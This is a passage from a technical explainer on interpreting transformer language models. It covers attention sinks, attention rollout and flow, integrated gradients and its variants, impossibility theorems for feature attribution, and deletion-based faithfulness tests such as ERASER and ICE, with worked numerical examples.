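In GPT-2, the sink therefore depends on the position and hardly at all on the word there. But this can't be the only mechanism, because many other models have no query bias, or encode position differently, and still develop sinks.

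Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, studied five such models, which encode position by rotating the queries and keys. Changing the rotation of the first key did little to reduce the sink. They suggest that the sink arises instead because the first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, and its heads pass on a single value vector without mixing in any others.

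To test this, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. They counted a head as having a sink at that position if the token received more than 0.3 of the head's attention on average. The share of heads with a sink there rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama-2 7B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B. The effect was much weaker in a Mistral model, where the share rose from 4% to 15%. An ordinary word can thus become a sink because of which positions it can attend to.

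Researchers also disagree about whether sinks do anything besides keeping a head's output small. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, studied models that process video, audio and text. They removed individual heads from Qwen2.5-Omni and tested it on questions about what is visible or audible in a video. Removing a head with an average sink weight of 0.76 raised the overall score by 1.36 points, but removing another with a weight of 0.78 lowered it by 3.91. They conclude that the value vectors of sinks carry useful information.

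The second head might instead be useful on the few occasions when it attends elsewhere, like the apostrophe head in Gemma. In another experiment, Yoo and colleagues disabled the sink by setting the largest number in its key to zero. Accuracy on one test fell from 65.8% to 61.3%. Accuracy could also fall if the sink only allowed heads to do nothing, because disabling it would force them to attend to something irrelevant.

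Their most direct evidence is that three scores improved by 0.3 to 0.7 points when they turned the outputs of heads at other positions slightly towards the sink's value vector. The gains are small but suggest that the vector's direction matters. Yoo and colleagues describe the vector as a bias that the heads add to the output at every position.

In a left-to-right transformer, information from later positions can't reach the first one. If every prompt begins with the same marker, the marker's value vector is therefore always the same, and a large attention weight on it never means that it supplied information specific to the question.

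Deleting the sink from a heat map and rescaling the other weights can also mislead. If a head gives 0.95 to the sink, 0.04 to "plate" and 0.01 to "cat", rescaling turns the last two into 0.8 and 0.2, which makes a nearly idle head look focused on "plate".

Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens over several passes and can attend in both directions. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found that the attention sinks in these models move from one pass to the next. The sinks again had short value vectors, with an average length of 2.36 in one model compared with 7.60 for other tokens.

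### Tracing attention back to the input words

After the first layer, the vector at a position contains information from other words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues studied this mixing in BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). They could largely recover the original word from the vector at its position, though less well in later layers. The word's own share of the vector fell with depth but usually remained the largest single contribution.

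Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways to trace attention back to the input, called attention rollout and attention flow. Both average the weights over the heads in each layer. They then allow for the residual connection, which carries each position's existing vector forward, by assuming that half of the new vector comes from the old one:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

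Here $W$ is the table of averaged attention weights and $I$ is the identity matrix, which links each position to itself. Rollout multiplies these adjusted tables together, from the last layer back to the first.

Consider a two-layer model reading just "plate it was". In the first layer, "it" gives 0.8 of its attention to "plate" and 0.2 to itself, while "was" gives 0.2 to "plate", 0.2 to "it" and 0.6 to itself. In the second layer, "was" gives 0.8 to "it" and 0.2 to itself. The adjusted weights are:

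| Layer and position | "plate" | "it" | "was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, "it" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| First layer, "was" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Second layer, "was" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Information can get from "plate" to the final vector at "was" by two routes. It can pass through "it", with a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or reach "was" in the first layer and stay there, with a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Rollout adds these and gives "plate" a score of 0.22.

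Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could pass from each input word to the final position. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The route through "it" can carry 0.4 and the other 0.1, so the flow from "plate" is 0.5.

| Input word | Last-layer attention at "was" | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "plate" | 0 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
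| "it" | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| "was" | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.6 |

Both methods show that "plate" could have affected the result, which the last-layer weights don't show. The flow scores add up to more than one because the method calculates each separately.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. For "the key to the cabinets", the model needs to use "key" and ignore "cabinets". They compared each method's ranking of the words with two other rankings, one based on how much the output changed when they replaced a word with an unknown token and the other based on the gradient. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

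| Measure | Replacing words | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout, last layer | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow, last layer | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow do much better than last-layer attention but hardly better than first-layer attention, except that flow has a larger advantage when the methods are compared with gradients. First-layer weights apply to single words, and they seem nearly sufficient for this simple task. On a larger model that classifies film reviews, raw attention, rollout and flow all had very low correlations with the gradient, between 0.09 and 0.14 in the last layer.

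Both methods also treat attention weights as amounts of information and ignore the value vectors. If the head at "it" takes a very short vector from "plate", rollout still gives "plate" a score of 0.22. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for what rollout calculates, not for how the model's vectors change.

Rollout also gives the same scores whichever class has the highest logit, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes in a study of systems that look for defects in industrial products. So for a film review, it can't separate the words that favor "positive" from those that favor "negative".

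In language models that read from left to right, more positions can attend to early tokens, so attention rollout and attention flow both favor those tokens. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this first. *AtMan* (2023) reports a test of an adapted version of rollout on such a model, where the task was to locate the passage relevant to a question. Rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes attention scores and measures the effect on the output. Rollout was not designed for such models, so the result is more a reason for caution about using it on them than a fair comparison. Attention flow was too slow to test. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text can multiply attention flow's running time by 16.

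### Different weights with the same output

The 2019 experiments showed that different attention weights can lead to the same prediction. Brunner and colleagues proved a stronger result for transformers. On long texts, different weights can give exactly the same output from a head, so the difference between them has no effect on the rest of the network.

Each value vector in BERT has 64 numbers. Alternative weights must therefore meet up to 64 conditions to leave the head's output unchanged, plus one more because they must add up to one. A text of 128 tokens has 128 weights at each position, so after these 65 conditions at least 63 weights are free to vary. With 1,000 tokens, at least 935 are free. The weights must also stay positive, but softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so they can nearly always change at least slightly.

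Brunner and colleagues therefore split the attention weights into a part that affects the output, which they call effective attention, and a part that doesn't. In texts shorter than 64 tokens, effective attention is identical to ordinary attention, but the two diverge as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, the large peak of attention on separators disappears from the effective weights, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that separators contribute little. Effective weights can be negative, though, so they can't be read as proportions. Kobayashi and colleagues also object that the method only removes weight that has no effect, whereas vector length measures the size of each remaining effect.

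*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) challenges the proof for taking the attention weights as given. A head has to compute its weights from queries and keys, which limits the alternatives it can produce, so the size of the key vectors matters. Wiegreffe and Pinter raise a similar objection to choosing alternative weights by hand. But even if a head can't produce the alternatives, part of its actual weights may still have no effect on the output.

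### The residual path and the feed-forward networks

Rollout assumes by convention that half of each new vector comes from the old one. If the old vector is much longer than what the heads add, its true share could be closer to 0.9. Using 0.9 in the "plate it was" example lowers the rollout score of "plate" from 0.22 to 0.02 and raises that of "was" from 0.48 to 0.88. The attention weights are the same in both cases, so they can't show which share is more accurate.

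The feed-forward networks are harder to include because they don't compute weighted averages. An attention head might bring "not" and "good" to the same position, and a feed-forward network might then combine them into evidence for a negative review. A heat map would show only that the head brought the two words together. Rollout and flow also omit the feed-forward step. Feed-forward networks affect later attention patterns too. In the GPT-2 experiment, skipping all of them halved the average weight on the first position.

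The effect of a head's output also depends on what the other components have added to the vector, because GPT-2 applies layer normalization before each attention layer and feed-forward network, and again before computing the logits. Layer normalization subtracts the vector's average, divides the result by its standard deviation, and applies a learned rescaling. If a head adds 1 to a number in the vector, the division reduces that contribution to about 0.5 when the standard deviation is 2, and to about 0.1 when it is 10.

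Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect on the logits by treating the final LayerNorm divisor as fixed, although removing the head's output changes it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared these estimates with the effect of actually subtracting the head's output. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the two differed by an average of 49% of the effect's size. After the team retrained GPT-2 models to work without the changing divisor, the error fell to zero, with only a small loss of performance.

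Normalization also affects the model's confidence, in a way that attention maps don't show. Baroni and colleagues examined three units in the last feed-forward network of GPT-2 Medium that change all the logits by about the same amount, which alone would leave the output probabilities unchanged. But these units write large vectors, so they can increase the divisor used in normalization and shrink the gaps between logits, much as a higher temperature would. Fixing each unit at its average value worsened the original model's predictions but not those of the model without normalization.

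Removing normalization also helps separate attention sinks from the very large vectors that usually accompany them. Retraining the model without normalization reduced the vector at the first position from nearly ten times the length of those elsewhere to a similar length, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%.

### Designs that change what there is to read

Some newer models are designed to reduce attention sinks, and Kiya and colleagues cite Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's gpt-oss as examples of the growing interest in this. One approach is gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by learned factors that depend on the input. The head can then shrink its output directly instead of attending to a short vector.

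With a gate, the heat map may look cleaner, but the weights are still incomplete. If a head gives "plate" a weight of 0.8 and the gate is 0.05, the value vector from "plate" enters the output at 0.04 times its length. Judging the contribution of "plate" by the 0.8 alone ignores the gate, which is the same mistake as ignoring the length of the value vector.

Gates don't always improve a model. Zhang and colleagues added them to diffusion language models converted from ordinary ones. Accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning rose from 35.2% to 42.0% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but fell from 59.5% to 52.9% in one with 1.5 billion. Adding a dedicated sink token, which attends only to itself, raised accuracy to 48.9% in the smaller model and 61.3% in the larger one.

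Linear attention, which hybrid models use in most of their layers, changes more because it has no softmax. In its simplest form, the output at position $i$ is

$$\text{output}_i = q_i \Big(\sum_{j \le i} k_j^\top v_j\Big) = \sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

The model keeps the sum in brackets as a single table of numbers and adds to it as each token arrives, so it doesn't need to compare every pair of tokens. The second form of the equation shows that each earlier token still has a coefficient, $q_i \cdot k_j$, which researchers could compute. But these coefficients aren't shares of a total, because they can be negative and don't have to add up to one. They might be 3 for "plate" and −2 for "cat", for example. In versions that fade or overwrite old entries in the table, finding the coefficients takes further calculations.

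Even with ordinary softmax attention, there are often no weights to inspect after a model has run. For a text of 10,000 tokens, each head has about 50 million weights, and the 1,024 heads of the smallest Llama 3.1 model have about 51 billion in total. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention avoid storing them. They process the text in blocks, keeping only a running total of the exponentials and a running sum of the weighted value vectors, and produce the same output. Yoo and colleagues point out that methods that rely on attention maps are poorly suited to these implementations.

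The weights are still part of the calculation, and researchers with access to the model can recompute them from the queries and keys for the heads and positions they want to study. This extra computation removes one of attention's main attractions, since the heat map is no longer a by-product of the prediction.

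## How integrated gradients assigns credit to input words

Integrated gradients treats the whole network as one function from input numbers to an output, and divides a change in that output among the input words. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image, text and chemistry models.

### Why a plain gradient fails

The gradient for an input number is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly, so it is a natural first measure of importance. In a linear model, multiplying each gradient by its input gives that input's exact contribution. If the output is $3x_1 + 2x_2$, the gradients are 3 and 2 everywhere, and the contributions are $3x_1$ and $2x_2$.

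The trouble starts when an output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore 0 and gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

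When a classifier is confident, its probabilities hardly respond to further changes in the logits. A word may therefore be the main reason for the classifier's confidence and still have a gradient close to zero.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients avoids this by measuring the gradient all the way from the reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

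Here $F$ is the output and $x_i$ is the $i$-th input number. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the input numbers move together in a straight line from their reference values to their actual values. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the factor in front is how far the $i$-th number moves.

In the example, with a reference input of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance from the reference to the input is 2, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

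For a real network, nobody can solve the integral exactly, so software replaces it with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the example, this gives 0.8 with five steps and 0.96 with 25. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so the method needs far more computation than a single gradient.

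### The axioms

The exact attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the actual output and the reference output. Users can check the approximation against this property, called completeness. If the approximate attributions don't add up to the difference, they should add steps.

Completeness is one of several properties, or axioms, that Sundararajan and colleagues used to justify the method. They turned to axioms because every experiment they could think of confused a bad attribution method with a badly behaved model or an unnatural test input. Their other main requirements are:

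- If the input and the reference differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets some credit. The plain gradient fails this test.
- A feature that the function doesn't depend on gets no credit.
- Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they are built.
- If a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
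- If two features are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the input and the reference, they get equal credit.

Requiring identical scores for networks with identical outputs is sensible for assigning credit, but it limits what the method can reveal about reasoning. For example, one network might add numbers by carrying the 1, while another uses two parallel paths, as Anthropic's researchers found Claude does. If their outputs agreed on every input, integrated gradients would give them the same scores.

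The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies these axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods.

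The uniqueness proof is persuasive only if its axioms are, and other reasonable methods can assign credit differently. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with an input of (1, 3) and a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the whole path. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the features to their actual values one at a time and averages over every order, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

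### Choosing the reference input

The attributions also depend on where the path starts. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, and let the actual input be (1, 1). The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$.

From the baseline (0, 0), $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together. Each gradient goes from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so each input gets a credit of 0.5. From the baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ doesn't change, so it gets 0. The gradient for $x_2$ is 1 throughout, so $x_2$ gets all the credit.

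Both answers are correct. The first divides up the change from having neither feature to having both, and the second describes adding $x_2$ when $x_1$ is already there. A feature that has the same value in the reference and the input never gets any credit, so someone who sees only the scores 0 and 1 could easily conclude that $x_1$ is irrelevant, even though setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

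Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline input that contains no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image for an object recognizer. Such a baseline is harder to find for text. If a classifier gives a blank review a 0.6 probability of being negative and the actual review 0.9, the attributions add up to only the 0.3 difference.

For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses vectors of zeros as the reference input. A zero vector is not a valid word, but the paper argues that it represents unimportance because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. In its translation example, the reference keeps the start and end markers. Doing the same in a transformer would guarantee the start marker a score of zero, even if most heads gave it most of their attention.

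Another common baseline is the embedding of the padding token, which fills unused positions when a model processes texts of different lengths. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that this vector is untrained and could happen to lie close to a meaningful word, and prefers the mask token, which models like BERT learn to treat as a stand-in for any word. But GPT-2 and some other language models have no mask token.

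### From numbers to words

In BERT-base, each token's embedding has 768 numbers. Integrated gradients scores each number separately, and researchers usually add up a token's scores to get its attribution. If a token had only three numbers, with scores of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, its attribution would be 0.4. Adding the scores keeps the method complete, meaning the token attributions still sum to the difference in output.

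Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network, not a transformer, that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. Most of the credit went to the expected words, such as "how many" in questions that ask for a number. But "charles" got credit as a sign of a yes-or-no question, which suggests that the network had learned an accidental pattern from its training data. Attributions are useful here because a developer can test this suspicion by replacing "charles" with another name.

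The straight path is less natural for text than for images. Darkening a photograph halfway still leaves a recognizable image, but the point halfway between the vector for "good" and the padding vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021) argue in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that gradients at such points may be unreliable because the model was trained only on the vectors of actual words.

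Discretized integrated gradients follows a crooked path that stays closer to the vectors of real words. It starts at the actual word, picks a nearby word, and adjusts that word's vector where necessary so that each number in it moves only towards the reference. It then repeats this from the nearby word. In a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the method reduced the average distance between the points on the path and the nearest word from 0.344 to as little as 0.227.

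The crooked path makes the integral harder to approximate. Adding steps to a straight path reduces the error, but adding them in the discretized method changes the path, and the error grew. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between the existing points. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compromises by first marking evenly spaced points on the straight line and then looking for words near each one.

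Enguehard instead objects that all the words change at once, so the sentences along the path could mean something quite different from the original, even if every point on the path were a real word. His sequential version moves one word at a time from the mask to its actual value and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed.

He compared the methods by removing the 20% of words that each one ranked highest and measuring the average fall in the predicted class's probability. For DistilBERT on sentences from film reviews, with padding as the reference, the fall was 0.25 for ordinary integrated gradients, 0.31 for the discretized version and 0.47 for the sequential one. With the mask token as the reference, the figures were 0.45, 0.38 and 0.47. Switching the reference to the mask token improved ordinary integrated gradients much more than discretizing the path did. With the mask token, the ordinary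 method produced a larger fall than the discretized one for all nine combinations of model and dataset.

Enguehard notes that the sequential version's scores for a word's vector add up to the difference between the output for the full sentence and the output with that word masked. Summed into one score per word, they are the leave-one-out measure that Jain and Wallace used, with a mask instead of a deletion. This explains why the sequential version does well in a test that removes words. Masking each word once gives the same number, so the integration is unnecessary for this purpose. Computing the sequential scores took about five days for 2,000 IMDB reviews on BERT.

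Sequential scores also don't add up to the total change in output. For the function $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), with 0 standing for a masked word, each feature gets a score of 1, because masking either one removes the whole output. The scores sum to 2, but the output rises by only 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

### Integrating over attention weights

The same formula can assign credit to attention weights instead of input words. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, take the attention weights $A$ of all the heads in one layer of BERT, start from zero, and raise them in proportion to their actual values:

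$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

Here $A_h$ is the table of weights for head $h$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A connection between two positions gets a high score only if it has a substantial weight and the output responds to that weight.

In one example, BERT correctly classified two sentences as contradictory. The separator tokens had large attention weights but little attribution, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that these tokens have short vectors. Most of the credit went to connections between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second. When Hao and colleagues removed attention heads from the model, attribution scores were also a better guide to which heads mattered than average attention weights were.

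The starting point is questionable, though. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the weights at each position add up to 0.5, which softmax can never produce. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) adds that a transformer with some of its attention set to zero is not neutral, because other heads and the residual path remain active. The method also scores connections between positions rather than input words.

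### Which output to explain

Integrated gradients can explain any number the model computes, and the choice of number affects the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues define $F$ as an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability. Suppose the gap between the logits of a two-class model is 0 at the baseline, and two words each add 4 to it. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9997, and each word gets a credit of about 0.25. If the text had a third word with the same effect, each would get only about 0.17. If we explain the gap instead of the probability, each word gets 4 in both texts.

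Researchers who study language models often use the logit of the next token, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) does in its proposed method. A logit doesn't level off as a probability does, but it can rise without changing the prediction, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

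Suppose that "clean" and "empty" are the only possible next tokens and that their logits are equal for the reference input. The word "plate" adds 1 to the logit of "clean", and a comma adds 5 to both logits. The attributions are:

| Output to explain | "plate" | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "clean" | 1 | 5 |
| Probability of "clean" | 0.23 | 0 |
| Logit of "clean" minus logit of "empty" | 1 | 0 |

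With the logit as the target, the comma gets five times as much credit as "plate", although the comma doesn't change any probability. Real models may have similar effects, since Baroni and colleagues found units in GPT-2 Medium that move all the logits by about the same amount.

The log probability, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) gives as an example of a target for gradient attribution, also does not change when every logit shifts by the same amount. But it compares the chosen token with every alternative at once. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) proposes explaining why a model predicts one token instead of one specific alternative. For example, the input word "plate" might be the main reason for predicting "clean" instead of "gone", while the input word "licked" might be the main reason for predicting "clean" instead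 of "broken".

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses the difference between two logits in this way with its own attribution method. Integrated gradients can be applied to the difference just as easily, because the attributions for the difference are those for the first logit minus those for the second. However, the user has to choose the alternative token, and if it is badly chosen, the attributions accurately explain a comparison of little interest.

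### Different functions with the same attributions

Even with a suitable target and reference, the attributions leave out a lot, including how features combine. For example, the product $x_1 x_2$ and the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ both equal 0 at the reference (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1), and integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5 in both cases. At (1, 0), however, the product is 0 and the average is 0.5, because only the product needs both features to be nonzero.

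If "clean" becomes likely only when the text contains both "licked" and "plate", the model behaves like a product of two inputs. Equal scores for the two words wouldn't show this, because the words could also get equal scores if each contributed separately. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves the related result that attributions scoring each feature separately can't model some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. This would help with "licked" and "plate" if the method grouped them together, but a 20-word text has 190 pairs of words and over a million possible groups.

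### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who sees only a feature's attribution and wants to know how changing that feature somewhat would affect the output. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help.

The theorems cover any method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model sums a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

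One assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the reference lies outside the range of interest. The other is that, for any behavior near the actual input, the class of possible models includes ones that behave that way there and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that neural networks of reasonable complexity satisfy the second assumption.

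Under these assumptions, they prove that any local behavior is compatible with any attribution. For example, suppose there is one feature, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. One model is $f(x) = x$. Another rises to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in both cases. Yet increasing $x$ slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

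It follows that no rule based only on the attribution can be reliably better than guessing at whether a model responds to a feature. If a rule detects the response at least 80% of the time for every model that responds to the feature, then for some model that doesn't respond, it gives a false alarm at least 80% of the time. A positive attribution doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that changing the feature would have no effect.

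The plain gradient fails when the output has levelled off, but it can be used to answer this kind of question if the change is small enough. It describes the function at the actual input, while integrated gradients also depends on how the function behaves far from that input.

Integrated gradients can be partly defended on the grounds that it was designed for a different question. It divides up the total change in the model's output between the reference and the input, and completeness guarantees that the attributions add up to this change. If the reference differs from the text in only one word, the word's attribution is exactly the effect of restoring it. It is also unclear what increasing a word slightly would mean. However, Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proofs extend to discrete features with more than a few values, and a position in a text can hold any word in the vocabulary.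 People also often use attributions to predict what would happen if they changed a word.

The theorems also concern the worst case over a class of models, and attributions may be more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, so they tested small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a feature and which way to change that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

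These experiments weaken the defense, but they don't show whether it holds for text, because none of the models was a language model. The image tests also treated single pixels as features, and a single pixel rarely matters as much as a word, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

The best defense of integrated gradients may be that nobody has to rely on the attribution alone, since anyone who can compute gradients can also run the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing this, though it can take a lot of compute. They calculate that, if there is a limit on how quickly the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a group of ten features over 90% of the time, without false alarms. Attributions could still help by suggesting which words to change first.

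### Measurements on recent language models

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared integrated gradients with its own attribution method, attention rollout and several others on a larger language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model recalled facts, answered questions about a passage and judged film reviews. By the paper's measures, its own method was the most faithful on all three tasks, but an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

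Such comparisons also depend on the details of the test. In some tests, a token's score sets the probability that it stays in the text, so a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out that this alone can improve the method's result.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, doubt that better attribution methods can solve the problem for models trained in the usual way. They object that gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, while people usually want to know what would happen if a word were removed. This applies more to the plain gradient than to integrated gradients, which covers the whole path from the reference to the input. Their stronger objection is that zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks are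 unlike anything the model saw in training, so its output for them may not show what the word contributed.

Madsen and colleagues train the model to handle missing words. Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, learns by filling in masked tokens, so masked inputs resemble its training data. To score a word, Madsen and colleagues replace it with the mask and record how much the output logit falls. Unlike integrated gradients, this doesn't require a path through points that aren't words. But if two words were both necessary, each would get credit for the whole effect. And because the score is based on a single logit, a word that raises all the logits equally would still get credit.

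## Testing attention and gradient explanations by changing the input

If an explanation has picked out the words a model relied on, deleting those words should change the output, and keeping only those words should preserve it. Anyone who can run the model can check this, whether the explanation came from attention weights, integrated gradients or a guess. The results are not straightforward to interpret, because deleting words produces text unlike the text the model was trained on.

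### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Many of these tests use two scores from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues. It collects text datasets in which people have marked the snippets that support each answer. As *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes them, both scores measure a change in the model's confidence:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r)$$

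$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class for the full text $x$, and $r$ is the set of words the explanation ranks highest. The comprehensiveness test removes the words in $r$ from the text, and the sufficiency test removes all the other words.

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and an explanation selects the words "terrible" and "boring". If the probability falls to 0.55 without these words, the comprehensiveness is 0.35. If the probability is 0.85 when the classifier is given only these words, the sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Confusingly, a lower sufficiency score means that the words are more nearly sufficient.

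An explanation can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose the review also contains "awful", and any one of "terrible", "boring" and "awful" is enough for a negative prediction. Selecting only "terrible" then gives a sufficiency near zero, which is good. The comprehensiveness is also near zero, which is bad, because "boring" and "awful" still lead to a negative prediction when "terrible" is removed.

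Selecting the whole text would give a perfect sufficiency score of zero, so researchers compare explanations that select the same share of the words. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) averages each score over selections of different sizes, up to half of the words.

### What deletion does to a text

Deleting a word removes the evidence it carried but also breaks the sentence. A classifier trained on whole reviews may become less certain when given fragments, whichever words are missing. Suppose that deleting an explanation's top words lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, and deleting the same number of random words lowers it to 0.65. The explanation's comprehensiveness is then 0.30, only 0.05 higher than the 0.25 for random words.

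*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how much the scores can depend on a model's response to altered text. It adds a step that detects whether an input was altered for the test, so the model can respond differently to altered inputs. On Evidence Inference, one of the ERASER datasets, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65. The model's F1 score on the task stayed at 58.2.

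An ordinary model probably doesn't contain such a detector, but training places few limits on what a model does with fragments. Two models that behave identically on all normal text could therefore get very different scores for the same explanations.

### Comparing an explanation with random words

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) addresses part of this problem by comparing each explanation with 50 random sets of words from the same text. Each set has as many words as the explanation selects, so they all leave equally short fragments. The explanation's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats.

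The test keeps the selected words and changes the rest. It then calculates how much of the original prediction is left:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its prediction. Subtracting the score for an empty text corrects for any bias toward that prediction that doesn't depend on the review.

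In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text a score of 0.50. Attention ranks "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest. If we delete the other words, the score is 0.72, so the retention is

$$\frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} \approx 0.79$$

The explanation beats 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%.

Basu and Chakraborty also test replacement, which swaps the unselected words for words from other texts in the dataset. They exclude words that are closely associated with a label. The example becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", with a score of 0.61, so the retention is

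$$\frac{0.61 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} \approx 0.39$$

The win rate falls to 68%. Both tests use the same model and explanation, so the difference comes entirely from what happened to the other words. Basu and Chakraborty call the second result "weakly faithful", although elsewhere they describe any win rate above 60% as faithful.

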